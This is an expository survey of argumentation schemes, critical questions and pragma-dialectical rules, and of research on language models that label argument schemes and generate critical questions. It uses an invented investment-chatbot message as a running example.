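# Language models that ask critical questions and follow rules of argument

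## Argumentation schemes, critical questions and the rules of critical discussion

Argumentation theory studies how people support claims with reasons and how other people test those reasons. It draws on philosophy, linguistics, communication studies and computer science. It deals mainly with everyday arguments, which rarely take the form of a proof. For example, a patient accepts a treatment because a doctor recommends it, or a voter opposes a tax because of what it might do to prices. The field offers two tools for testing such arguments. The first is a catalogue of common patterns of reasoning, each with questions that a careful listener should ask. The second is a set of rules that people must follow to settle a disagreement fairly through discussion. Since 2024, researchers have had large language models apply both tools, partly in the hope of helping people resist misleading arguments,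 including those that AI produces.

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. It writes a reply by adding one token at a time. The text a user or developer gives it is called the prompt, which can include instructions as well as a question. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt that told a chatbot to play four characters, including one who challenges the user's starting points and another who points out fallacies. Prompting does not change the numerical parameters that the model uses to compute its output. Developers can adjust these by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as arguments paired with good questions.

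### An invented example

Most of the theory fits on one small case, which is invented. An investment chatbot sends a user this message:

> Leading analysts recommend Fund B. Most of our clients already hold it. Those who wait will miss this year's gains, so you should move your savings today.

The chatbot's owner earns a high fee on Fund B, which the message does not mention. Even if every factual statement in the message is true, the user may not have good reason to move the money.

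### Schemes and critical questions

An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of reasoning that supports its conclusion only provisionally. *Argumentation Schemes*, a 2008 book by Walton, Reed and Macagno, collects sixty-five of them. In its opening example, a hiker in the Canadian mountains sees what look like bear tracks and concludes that a bear has passed. This is an argument from sign, which infers a fact from a sign that generally accompanies it. Tricksters could have planted the tracks, but the conclusion is reasonable until someone finds evidence that they did. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that new information can force a person to withdraw the conclusion even though the premises were acceptable. With a deductively valid argument, by contrast, anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion contradicts themselves.

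Logic textbooks long classified many of these patterns as fallacies. Walton and colleagues think this was a mistake, since neither courts nor ordinary life could do without expert testimony. People need a way to tell a strong use of a pattern from a weak one, and critical questions supply it. A critical question is one whose answer could undermine an argument by exposing a weak premise or a weak step to the conclusion. Arthur Hastings attached lists of such questions to patterns of argument in his 1963 doctoral thesis. The patterns are older. *Argumentation Schemes* (Macagno, Walton and Reed, 2017), an article that shares the book's main title, traces them to Aristotle's lists of stock arguments.

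Critical questions shift the burden of proof between listener and speaker. A listener who accepts the premises of an argument that fits a scheme is provisionally committed to its conclusion, but may then ask one of the scheme's critical questions. If the speaker has no adequate answer, the argument defaults and the listener is no longer committed to the conclusion. A good answer restores the argument's weight.

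Argument from expert opinion is the scheme that researchers have examined most closely. In the 2008 version it runs:

- **Major premise:** source E is an expert in a subject domain S that contains proposition A.
- **Minor premise:** E asserts that A is true.
- **Conclusion:** A is true.

Six critical questions go with it. The table lists them as worded in the 2008 book and repeated in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are* (Walton, 2010), and shows how they apply to the invented message.

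| Name | Critical question | Applied to Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | Who are these analysts, and what is their record? |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Do they know this type of fund? |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | Did they recommend it for savers like this one? |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | Does anyone pay them to recommend it? |
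| Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Do other analysts advise against it? |
| Backup evidence | Is E's assertion based on evidence? | What figures support the recommendation? |

The message falls short on the top row because it names no analyst. In a later paper, *On a razor's edge* (2014), Walton lists failing to name the expert among the most common faults in everyday appeals to expertise.

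The six questions do not all have the same force. According to Walton, simply asking any one of four of them defeats the argument unless the speaker replies, because anyone who cites an expert already takes for granted that the person is credible, works in the right field, said something that implies the claim and had evidence for it. A listener who questions the expert's trustworthiness or consistency with other experts must bring some support for the doubt, because nobody assumes without evidence that an expert is dishonest or at odds with colleagues. This is awkward for the Fund B user, who does not know about the fee, the most damaging fact in the case. The fee also goes to the chatbot's owner, whereas the questions are about E, the expert cited. A user who puts the analysts in the place of E could get six satisfactory answers and never hear of the fee. The user would learn of it from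 these questions only by treating the chatbot or its owner as the source whose reliability is in doubt.

Mizrahi and Walton also disagree about how strongly an expert's word supports a claim. In a 2013 paper, Mizrahi argues that arguments from expert opinion give weak support or none even when their premises are true, and cites evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance. Walton replies in *On a razor's edge* that Mizrahi has reduced the scheme to its barest form, "an expert says so, therefore it is so", and that the argument grows stronger with each critical question the speaker answers. Walton thus explains why questioning matters, but he does not establish how often expert claims turn out to be true once the questions have been answered, which Mizrahi's evidence puts in doubt.

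The last step of the Fund B message, from wanting gains to moving the money, uses a different scheme with its own critical questions. The 2008 book calls it practical reasoning: a person has a goal, an action would serve it, so the person should take the action. In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) illustrate this scheme with an argument from an American election debate, that raising the minimum wage would make the economy fairer. The critical questions are whether other goals conflict with that one, whether a different action would serve it better, and what side effects the action might have. A saver could apply the same questions to the message by asking whether there are cheaper funds and whether the money might be needed soon.

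Critical questions can also challenge an argument in different ways. Some give reasons to think the conclusion is false, which the philosopher John Pollock called rebutting. Others undercut the argument by breaking the link between its premises and its conclusion, which leaves open whether the conclusion is true. In Pollock's example, an object looks red under a red lamp. It may well be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. News of the fee would similarly undercut the chatbot's recommendation. Fund B could still be a good fund, but the recommendation would be a much weaker reason to believe it.

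In this tradition, a fallacy is typically an argument that follows a scheme but whose critical questions have no good answer. Walton (2010) argues that people fall for such arguments because each scheme has a corresponding mental shortcut that leaves out most of the conditions. For example, people may reason that A is true because an expert says so, or that they should avoid an action because it leads to a frightening consequence. These shortcuts are fast and often right, so a bad argument that triggers one can look like a good one. Walton also describes a worse fault, in which a speaker responds to a question about a medical claim with "You're not an expert" and so treats the expert's word as beyond question. This is a fallacy even if the premises are true, because the speaker closes off critical questions.

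### Critical discussion and its ten rules

That last fault concerns how a person behaves in a discussion, which is where the second tradition, pragma-dialectics, begins. This theory, developed by the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, judges argument by whether it helps to resolve a difference of opinion on the merits. Its standard is an ideal exchange called a critical discussion, in which a protagonist defends a standpoint and an antagonist doubts it. They resolve their difference when the protagonist gives up the standpoint or the antagonist gives up the doubt.

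A critical discussion has four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties identify their difference of opinion. In the opening stage, they settle what they both accept and how they will proceed. In the argumentation stage, the protagonist defends a standpoint and the antagonist replies with critical questions. In the concluding stage, the two decide whether the defence succeeded. Real conversations seldom follow this order, and people often leave the opening stage unspoken.

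Musi and colleagues used these stages to assess ChatGPT's reply, in April 2025, to a child's request for help in persuading parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT did not question the child's position (confrontation), did not ask why the child wanted the phone (opening), gave reasons on one side only (argumentation) and never reopened the standpoint (conclusion). They present this as an illustration and do not generalise from it. With their four-character prompt, the chatbots did ask for reasons, and one identified "all my friends have new smartphones" as an appeal to popularity.

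Ten rules govern the discussion. In the list that van Eemeren and Garssen give in *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, they come to this:

1. **Freedom:** do not stop the other party from stating or questioning a standpoint.
2. **Burden of proof:** defend your standpoint when someone asks you to.
3. **Standpoint:** attack only what the other party has actually put forward.
4. **Relevance:** defend a standpoint only with arguments that bear on it.
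5. **Unexpressed premise:** do not invent hidden premises for others or disown your own.
6. **Starting point:** do not pretend that something is agreed, or deny an agreement that exists.
7. **Validity:** reasoning that you present as logically conclusive must be logically valid.
8. **Argument scheme:** any other reasoning must use a suitable scheme and apply it correctly.
9. **Concluding:** drop a standpoint whose defence has failed, and drop doubts that a defence has answered.
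10. **Usage:** speak clearly, and do not twist the other party's words.

Any breach of the rules of critical discussion counts as a fallacy. Threatening an opponent breaks the freedom rule. Declaring that war is always wrong and challenging others to disprove it breaks the burden-of-proof rule. Opening with "everybody knows" breaks the same rule, since it presents a disputed claim as a fact that needs no defence. Arguing that Ecstasy must be harmless because nobody has proved it harmful breaks the concluding rule.

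The fifth rule concerns unstated premises, which an argument needs but the speaker does not voice. For example, "Most of our clients already hold it" supports buying Fund B only if what suits most clients also suits this user. Speakers leave premises out all the time, usually just to be brief, and this is usually harmless. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) reviews research on how such omissions can also serve manipulation. In a study of Italian campaign slogans, voters largely did not challenge contestable claims that the slogans only implied, but objected at once when pilot versions stated them outright. One explanation is that readers who supply a missing premise themselves take it for their own idea. Stating the premise openly also carries a risk, because a critic who words it unfairly misrepresents the speaker.

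Applying the rules to Fund B takes judgement. The appeal to other clients looks like a misapplied scheme, which rule 8 forbids. The word "today" puts pressure on the user but does not prevent a question. If the user asks who the analysts are and the chatbot only repeats its recommendation, it breaks the burden-of-proof rule, but nobody could know that from the opening message. No rule on the list plainly obliges a party to volunteer facts that count against its own standpoint, such as the fee. Van Eemeren and Garssen describe the rules as heuristics with no mechanical procedure behind them, and warn that students who know them by heart may still be unable to apply them.

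### Testing an argument and testing conduct

The two traditions overlap at rule 8. Pragma-dialecticians also pair schemes with critical questions, but they use three broad families of scheme (causal, symptomatic and comparison), while Walton and colleagues have sixty-five schemes. The main difference is that a scheme and its questions test an argument, and a reader can apply them to a single paragraph, whereas the rules test how people conduct a discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies likens the rules to a moral code for discussants and notes that some of them forbid moves that are not arguments, such as suppressing a point of view.

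Critical questions and the rules of critical discussion cannot replace each other. Walton (2010) matches twelve well-known fallacies to schemes, among them appeals to popular opinion, to consequences and to fear, but acknowledges that others, including begging the question and the red herring, fit no particular scheme. Walton also defines a fallacy differently from van Eemeren and Grootendorst. For Walton, it must appear correct to some degree and must obstruct the purpose of the dialogue. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst leave appearances out of their definition because an argument that fools one person may not fool another. A program that looks for fallacies therefore needs a fixed definition before anyone can judge whether it has found one.

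### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Rational persuasion changes a person's mind by offering reasons and evidence that the person can weigh, while manipulation influences people by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases. Philosophers have not agreed on a finer definition. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) starts from the broad idea of getting people to do what they were not at first inclined to do, but honest advice does that too, so the definition needs a further condition. The most influential account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that violates the standards the manipulator thinks beliefs, desires or emotions should meet. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* criticises this view but grants that it covers many standard cases and avoids counterexamples that damaged rival theories,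 such as those that define manipulation as hidden influence or as bypassing a person's reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists examples of tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation. One of them, peer pressure, resembles the remark about other clients in the Fund B message. Another, heightening a person's fear of one option, resembles the message's warning about missed gains. The silence about the fee works differently. The encyclopedia's entry on fallacies describes an explanation by Oswald and Herman in which a speaker who knows more than the listener presents what favours an argument and withholds what counts against it, so the listener can end up with a false picture of the situation even if every statement is true.

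So manipulation and fallacy can each occur without the other. An honest adviser may accidentally commit a fallacy by misjudging an expert's field. A dishonest adviser may name real analysts, quote them correctly and answer every question the client asks, yet still rely on the client never asking about fees.

### Five abilities

Recognising a pattern, asking a good question, detecting a breach, following a rule and protecting a listener are five different abilities, and a system may have one without the others. A model could correctly label the first sentence of the Fund B message as argument from expert opinion and then ask something useless about it, such as what an analyst is. It could also ask an excellent question without being able to name any scheme. It could spot an evasion in someone else's transcript and still be evasive when a user questions its own advice. Protecting a listener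 is harder still, because it also depends on the listener. A user might read a sharp question about who profits from Fund B, agree that it is fair, and move the savings anyway. Another might become so wary that they reject good advice along with bad.

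## Identifying the scheme behind an argument

A system that takes its questions from Walton's lists must first work out which list applies. Researchers call this scheme identification, or argumentation scheme mining. The full task has four parts: finding the arguments in a passage, supplying any premise or conclusion the speaker left out, naming the scheme each argument follows, and filling in that scheme's slots. For an appeal to expert opinion, the slots are the expert E, the subject S and the asserted proposition A. Most published accuracy figures measure only how well systems name the scheme.

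Identifying schemes is easy to confuse with several related tasks. Argument mining usually means finding claims and premises and working out which supports which. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) prompt GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models through a chain of such steps, including one that writes out unstated premises. On 42 short textbook arguments, the system picked the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time. The system does not identify schemes, which the team leaves to future work. In their study of argumentative reasoning, De Wynter and Yuan (2024) tested GPT models on argument mining and on matching arguments that answer one another. Stance classification is less similar to scheme identification. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 reached 91.9% accuracy on one large debate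 collection where the labels were "for" and "against".

Naming an argument's scheme also doesn't show whether the argument is good, since a sound appeal to an expert and a worthless one get the same label. A program can't identify fallacies from the labels alone, because schemes and fallacies do not match one to one, as *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) notes. Researchers can confuse recognizing schemes with detecting fallacies when they build tests, a complaint that *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) makes in its title.

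### The Fund B message, labelled

The invented message contains three arguments for the same advice. The table lists a scheme for each one, and a second label that a careful reader could defend.

| Text | Scheme | Slots | Left unsaid | Also defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading analysts recommend Fund B. | Expert opinion | E: "leading analysts"; S: investment; A: Fund B is a good buy | The analysts are experts on this kind of fund | Positive consequences |
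| Most of our clients already hold it. | Popular practice | Group: the firm's clients; practice: holding Fund B | What suits most clients suits this user | Popular opinion |
| Those who wait will miss this year's gains, so you should move your savings today. | Negative consequences | Action: waiting; result: missed gains | Missing the gains would be bad for this user | Practical reasoning |

The alternatives are plausible. A recommendation from analysts implies that buying would turn out well, so the appeal to expertise in the first sentence contains an argument from consequences. The second sentence reports what clients do, but a reader may take it as evidence of what they believe. The third warns of a loss and also presents an action as a means to a goal (gains).

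### Supplying what the speaker left out

Human readers disagree most visibly about the unstated parts of an argument, and Pastor and Oostdijk built their corpus to study these disagreements. It holds 1,482 English tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and immigration. At least three annotators worked on each tweet. When they saw an argument with a missing part, they split it into premises and a conclusion, identified the pattern connecting them and wrote out what was missing.

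The procedure has a formal core. Let *P* be the stated premises and *c* the conclusion. The argument is incomplete if *P* does not logically entail *c*. The annotator adds missing factual premises, Δ<sub>P</sub>, and an if-then sentence that expresses the scheme, Δ<sub>R</sub>, until everything together entails the conclusion:

*P* ∪ Δ<sub>P</sub> ∪ Δ<sub>R</sub> ⊢ *c*

In one tweet, the writer concludes that the vaccine was not proven to stop infection because Birx, an American health official, said so. The scheme is argument from position to know. The missing premise is that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines, and the if-then sentence is "If someone in such a position asserts something, it is true." The first Fund B argument works the same way once a reader adds that the analysts are experts on this kind of fund.

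Passing the entailment test proves little by itself. Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that any argument passes once someone adds "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". They rely on the scheme to restrict what an annotator may add, but the annotator can still misread the author.

Annotators agreed moderately on whether a tweet had an unstated part, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Alpha varied widely between batches, mostly depending on who was annotating. Some of the disagreement came from fatigue, since annotators said their work got worse after about two hours, but some did not. For a tweet praising Britain's National Crime Agency for its work against immigration crime, one annotator reconstructed an argument from goal, another gave a different reconstruction that was just as adequate, and a third found nothing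 missing.

Pastor and Oostdijk then trained one classifier on the majority label for each tweet and another on probabilities that reflected how the annotators had split. On 149 held-out tweets, the first found 61% of those with an unstated part and the second found 71%. The two classifiers also had different training objectives, so the gain may not come entirely from using the annotators' disagreement. Neither classifier generates the missing premise or identifies a scheme.

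### Training a classifier

The oldest method for identifying an argument's scheme is to train a program on arguments that people have labelled. Feng and Hirst (2011) and Lawrence and Reed (2016) did this with small collections and at most five schemes. Their programs relied on hand-picked features of the text and on keywords associated with each scheme. Progress was slow largely because labelled arguments were scarce, since labelling takes training and time.

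Language models can help with the shortage by writing examples on request. The NLAS corpus of 2024 contains 1,893 English arguments that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote to fit 20 of Walton's schemes, for and against each of 50 topics. Expert annotators checked them. The arguments state every premise explicitly, as textbook examples do.

Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence (2025), in *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue*, asked whether such examples prepare a classifier for real debate. They worked in four steps:

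1. They cut each NLAS argument into every possible incomplete version (one premise alone, a premise with the conclusion, and so on), which gave 23,471 fragments closer to the way people talk.
2. They trained RoBERTa, a smaller language model from 2019 that researchers commonly adapt to output labels, on the full arguments or on the fragments.
3. They trained it further on real arguments from four episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme.
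4. They tested it on a fifth episode.

The last two steps use a new corpus, QT-Schemes, which contains 441 arguments under 24 schemes. These were drawn from an initial set of 891 arguments from a real broadcast debate. The other 450, about half of the set, fit none of the schemes, and the test leaves them out. A system in ordinary use would constantly encounter such arguments and would need to recognise that no scheme on its list applies.

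### Prompting a model with definitions

Prompting needs little or no labelled data. The developer describes the schemes in the prompt, perhaps adds a few worked examples, and asks the model for a label. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, compared versions of this prompt across seven models. Adding examples helped most. With two examples per scheme, the best model did better with informal descriptions written by ChatGPT than with Walton's formal definitions. For most of the models, asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference or lowered the score.

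*R-Debater*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a working system that uses such a prompt. The system writes debate speeches with the help of a database of past ones, and an annotation agent labels every speech in that database. The agent's prompt contains seven schemes, each with a definition, a typical setting, an example and a description of how to analyse it. The agent reads one speech at a time and returns every scheme it finds, if any, with a reason of at most 40 words that cites the speech. A separate agent then grades how well the speaker used each scheme, from poor to excellent.

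On Chinese competitive debates, the annotation agent agreed with expert labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (again, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Experts had also assigned about 82% of the labels it gave. It got roughly one in eight of its yes-or-no decisions wrong, or about one per speech. These figures are good, but this version of the task is easier because the agent labels whole speeches, of 1,000 characters or more, without having to say where in them a scheme occurs. It can also give both labels when two are defensible.

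Another approach breaks the choice of scheme into smaller decisions. Visser and colleagues drew up a decision tree to help human annotators do this. Heinrich, Al Khatib and Stein, in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, use the tree to guide language models and compare this with offering all the labels at once. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues similarly wrote Visser's steps into their prompts, but saw no meaningful improvement.

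A developer can also have the model fill in a scheme's template over several turns of conversation, as DayDreamer, an entry in a 2025 contest on generating critical questions, does. For the first Fund B argument, one prompt could give the model the expert-opinion template and ask for E, S and A. The next could ask which premises are explicit in the message and which are implicit. Gaps in the completed template show what to ask about. If the model can put only "leading analysts" under E, for example, the first question is who those analysts are. However, the model may fill in every slot even when the text doesn't fit the template.

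### How accurate the labels are

The main results on Walton's schemes use macro F1. The F1 score for each scheme combines the share of arguments given that label that actually use the scheme with the share of arguments using the scheme that receive the label. Macro F1 averages these scores, counting rare and common schemes equally, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Arguments | Labels | Human agreement | Best model | Macro F1 |
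|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues | 686 from the debate site Kialo | 7 schemes | Moderate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.65 |
| Same | 339 of these | 4 schemes | Moderate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 |
| Same | 394 model-written, from NLAS | 4 schemes | Scheme chosen before writing | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 1.00 |
| Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues | One *Question Time* episode | 24 schemes | Kappa 0.39 | Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.29 |
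| Same | Same episode | 8 families of schemes | Kappa 0.39 (for single schemes) | RoBERTa, trained on NLAS and debates | 0.62 |

The second and third rows are the most informative to compare because they use the same four schemes. Models label model-written arguments perfectly and human ones much less well. The NLAS arguments often make the scheme explicit, with phrases such as "is an expert in neuroscience", while a Kialo user writes "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO" and leaves the reader to infer the rest. High scores on generated examples are therefore poor evidence of how well models label real text. RoBERTa's results also support this, since it scored 0.01 on the *Question Time* schemes after training only on complete NLAS arguments.

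Large models also have less of an advantage than one might expect. On the seven-scheme test, ERNIE, an older and smaller classifier, had already reached 0.63. On families of schemes, RoBERTa scored 0.62 and the best prompted model 0.35. Prompting won only on the full list of schemes, where there were too few real examples to train on. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues consider its score of 0.29 too low for automatic use.

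That 0.29 is unreliable, though, because several schemes, including argument from analogy and popular practice, have only one argument in the test episode. One right or wrong answer on such a scheme could move the average by about four points out of a hundred. The human labels are uncertain too, since two experts who both know the theory well reached a kappa of only 0.39. Models newer than those of 2024 may well score higher, but they would still be scored against labels on which experts often differ. *LLMs as annotators of argumentation* (Lindahl, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude performed about as well as human annotators on Swedish texts, in work that included labelling schemes. Such models may therefore be useful for cheap annotation, but matching human annotators doesn't guarantee the correct label, since people often agree only moderately on such tasks.

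None of the scores in the table covers the whole task, because people had already extracted the arguments from the text and nobody scored whether the models could fill the scheme's slots. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues read the explanations that Llama gave for its correct labels. Some were so general that they would fit any argument of that type, and others quoted the wrong part of the argument. A model can evidently name a scheme correctly without having located its parts.

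### Reconstruction as training data

Reconstructing arguments has a second use, which is to teach models to reason about arguments in general. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built an engine that turns a text into a numbered list of premises and a conclusion. It runs in a loop:

1. A language model checks the text for fallacies, because a faithful reconstruction of a bad argument must keep the flaw.
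2. The model writes out the premises, including unstated ones, and the conclusion.
3. It translates them into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows. Arguments with a formal fallacy skip this test.
4. The solver deletes premises that no proof needs, and the model translates the rest back into English.
5. A model acting as judge checks that the result is accurate, complete and free of padding. If it is not, the engine tries again with the judge's comments.

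The engine used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce 3,175 reconstructions, which form a dataset called Arguinas. Each has about eight premises on average, two fifths of them unstated in the original. Ryu and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on this data and then on seven other tasks, such as rating arguments, picking a missing premise and answering legal questions. Their models ranked first on six of the seven tasks and second on the other, compared with models trained on the tasks alone or on other preparatory data first. The gains varied widely. The larger model's score rose from 54.7 to 62.9 on legal reasoning, but only from 92.5 to 92.9 on one test of judging which argument is more convincing.

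The schemes' contribution is doubtful. Ryu and colleagues built one version of the engine around Walton's 60 schemes and another around four broad types: deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation. When a judge compared the two for faithfulness to the original text, the version with 60 schemes won 46.5% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, so the finer catalogue did not help, at least with faithfulness. None of the seven tasks requires naming a scheme, so the gains show the value of practice in laying out arguments, not in naming their schemes.

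### What a wrong label costs

Identifying an argument's scheme matters in practice because each scheme has its own critical questions. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, describes how knowing the scheme makes criticism systematic instead of improvised. It also scores an argument partly by the share of applicable critical questions that have answers, so an argument assigned the wrong scheme gets both the wrong questions and the wrong score.

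Suppose a model labels the first Fund B sentence as an argument from positive consequences. The list of question templates in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), a paper on another entry in the critical-question contest, then supplies "Are the positive consequences likely to occur?" The chatbot could reply with a chart of past returns, without anyone asking who the analysts are or whether anyone pays them. Models made this kind of mistake in tests by Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues. Expert opinion was the second most often mislabelled scheme on the Kialo arguments, and models mostly took it for an argument from example or from consequences. They mislabelled cause to effect most often, and also often took it for an argument from consequences.

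Other mistakes do less harm. If a model mistakes an argument from popular practice for one from popular opinion, the user gets questions about whether most clients believe in the fund and whether they have good evidence. These questions are slightly off target but still worth asking. A single accuracy figure counts both kinds of mistake equally. Even when the model labels the scheme and fills its slots correctly, the resulting questions can miss the argument's worst fault. With "leading analysts" in slot E, for example, the trustworthiness question does not bring out the owner's fee.

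The label may be unnecessary, since a model can ask who profits from the recommendation without classifying the argument. Half of the *Question Time* arguments fitted none of the available schemes, and a program that depends on a label must either force one on such arguments or produce no questions. A program that goes straight to the questions avoids this problem, and it can't pass on an early labelling error. But it lacks the checklist that a scheme provides. With the six questions for expert opinion at hand, a user or an auditor can see that nobody asked about the analysts' independence, which a list of good questions written without a scheme would not show. Several entries in the 2025 contest tested whether scheme labels also improve the questions themselves.

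## What makes a critical question useful, and how usefulness is measured

Researchers need a way to tell good questions from bad ones before they can test whether scheme labels improve a model's questions. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) introduced the test that the 2025 contest also used. A system reads one intervention (a speaker's turn in a debate or a post in an online discussion) and writes exactly three questions about it. Its score is the share of those questions that are useful.

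### Useful, unhelpful and invalid questions

A question is useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text. It is unhelpful if it is fair but its answer is unlikely to challenge an argument, for example because the answer is common sense or already in the text. An invalid question cannot challenge the text. The guidelines list five reasons for this label: the question rests on a misreading, is unrelated to the text, introduces a concept that is not in the text, is so general that it would fit any text, or is not critical of any argument.

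In one test text, taken from the BBC radio debate *The Moral Maze*, a speaker argues that a form of capitalism was not generating "sufficient surpluses", so money did not flow into industry. Asking how to define and measure sufficient surpluses is useful, because the argument depends on the claim that there were too few. Asking what the speaker means by "the developed world" is unhelpful, because the argument barely depends on it. Asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid, because the speaker never mentioned them.

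Whether a question is labelled useful or unhelpful can depend on a guess about its answer. In another text, Hillary Clinton says she opposed an agreement once its terms were laid out. The annotators labelled "Who negotiated the terms?" unhelpful. Calvo Figueras and Agerri concede that the answer would hurt her claim if she had negotiated the terms herself, but they think the question is unlikely to weaken it.

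The table applies the definition to the Fund B message. The labels are one strict reading of the guidelines.

| Question | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the "leading analysts", and what is their record? | Useful | If nobody can name them, the first argument fails |
| How many clients does the firm have? | Unhelpful | The number would hardly affect the case for buying |
| Which fund do most clients already hold? | Invalid | It only checks reading comprehension |
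| Do you like the idea of Fund B? | Invalid | It asks for an opinion |
| Isn't Fund B a bubble that will burst by spring? | Invalid | It is a rebuttal with a question mark, and the bubble is new |
| What assumptions does this argument make? | Invalid | It fits any text |
| Does the chatbot's owner earn a fee on Fund B? | Invalid | The message never mentions a fee |

The bubble question breaks the rule against new concepts because it supplies its own answer. Calvo Figueras and Agerri's prompt to the models gives suggesting possible answers as an example of introducing a new concept. A question can still ask about alternatives without naming one. For example, "Are there any alternative explanations?" counts as a useful question about the missing investment in the *Moral Maze* text.

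The ban on generic questions makes more sense for testing machines than for people. If a system printed the same list under every text, its output would not show that it had processed the text. A person, however, can use the same general question to examine many arguments, and some educators teach critical questions for that purpose. *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions* presents a mostly comprehensive set for assessing arguments, which students can learn to ask and discuss.

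### The question about the fee

The last row of the table is a problem because a strict annotator would reject its question, the only one that asks directly about the message's worst omission.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri first proposed the rule in 2024 because they worried that new topics would carry the model's own biases into the discussion. If a model asks whether the analysts have ever been convicted of fraud, it raises a suspicion that nothing in the message supports, and it could do the same to an honest adviser. They also wanted a task that a model could do without outside knowledge, since models often lack current facts and sometimes invent them.

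But manipulation by omission works because the relevant concept is missing from the text, and the rules allow few questions about a missing concept. A question that names the fee introduces a new concept, and "Who profits from this?" could fit almost any text. An annotator might well accept "Does anyone behind this recommendation gain if I buy Fund B?", which stays close to the message without naming the fee. The benchmark paper lists "Might Dr. Smith be biased?" as a proper question for an argument that cites a Dr Smith on sunscreen, although the argument contains nothing about bias. Annotators therefore have to use judgement when they apply the rule against new concepts, and a system that learns to follow it strictly may stop asking about undisclosed interests.

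### Walton's templates against a model's own questions

In their 2024 study, Calvo Figueras and Agerri looked for a source of good questions. They took 21 interventions from *The Moral Maze* and the 2016 American presidential debates, in which earlier researchers had marked the arguments and their schemes, and produced questions in two ways.

For the first, annotators filled in Walton's templates by hand. They dropped nine arguments because neither annotator could see how the text fitted its scheme label. The other 51 arguments yielded 129 questions, though about 39% of the filled-in templates needed editing for grammar.

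For the second, two small models from 2023, Llama 2 and Zephyr, wrote 495 candidate questions. These went through three filters:

1. **Does the question fit the text?** This removed 187 candidates. Of these, 66 were generic, 50 introduced new concepts, 46 attacked claims that the speaker did not hold, and 25 had other faults, such as not being questions. That left 308.
2. **Does it concern one of the marked arguments?** This was true of 191 questions. Some concerned several arguments, which made 294 pairs of a question and an argument. In 52 pairs the question asked the same thing as one of Walton's, so it passed without further checks.
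3. **Could the answer make the argument less acceptable?** For the remaining 242 pairs, the answer was yes in 155 cases.

After filtering, 137 different questions remained, or 28% of the candidates. This figure probably understates the models' ability, because the second filter removed 117 questions that fitted the text but matched no marked argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri acknowledge that some of these may be valid.

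Including a definition of critical questions in the prompt reduced the share of questions that fitted the text from 81% to 71% for Llama 2 and from 68% to 29% for Zephyr. With the definition, a third of Zephyr's output was generic.

The two sources tended to look for different weaknesses:

| What the question asks about | Walton's templates | Valid model questions |
|---|---|---|
| Link between premises and conclusion | 27% | 21% |
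| Evidence | 24% | 27% |
| Exceptions | 18% | 3% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| Reliability of a source | 11% | 3% |
| Alternatives | 5% | 3% |
| Definition of a term | 0% | 16% |
| Other | 5% | 10% |

Only a quarter of the valid model questions had a counterpart in the templates. The templates never ask what a term means, although both annotators thought such questions valid. The models rarely asked about exceptions or about the source. Missing questions about the source would be a serious problem for Fund B, since they are the most likely to uncover the fee. The percentages come from only 21 texts and depend partly on which schemes those texts contain, but they still gave Calvo Figueras and Agerri a reason to use both methods when they built a larger dataset.

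### The benchmark

The 2025 benchmark contains 220 interventions, averaging 738 characters, from four existing collections. Each comes with about 22 reference questions that people have already labelled. Some of these questions come from Walton's templates and the rest from Llama 3 70B.

| Collection | Interventions | Reference questions | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential debates, 2016 | 98 | 2,555 | 60% |
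| Online comments on airline rules | 83 | 1,597 | 66% |
| *The Moral Maze* | 25 | 584 | 54% |
| Reddit comments on the 2016 debates | 14 | 240 | 55% |
| Total | 220 | 4,976 | 61% |

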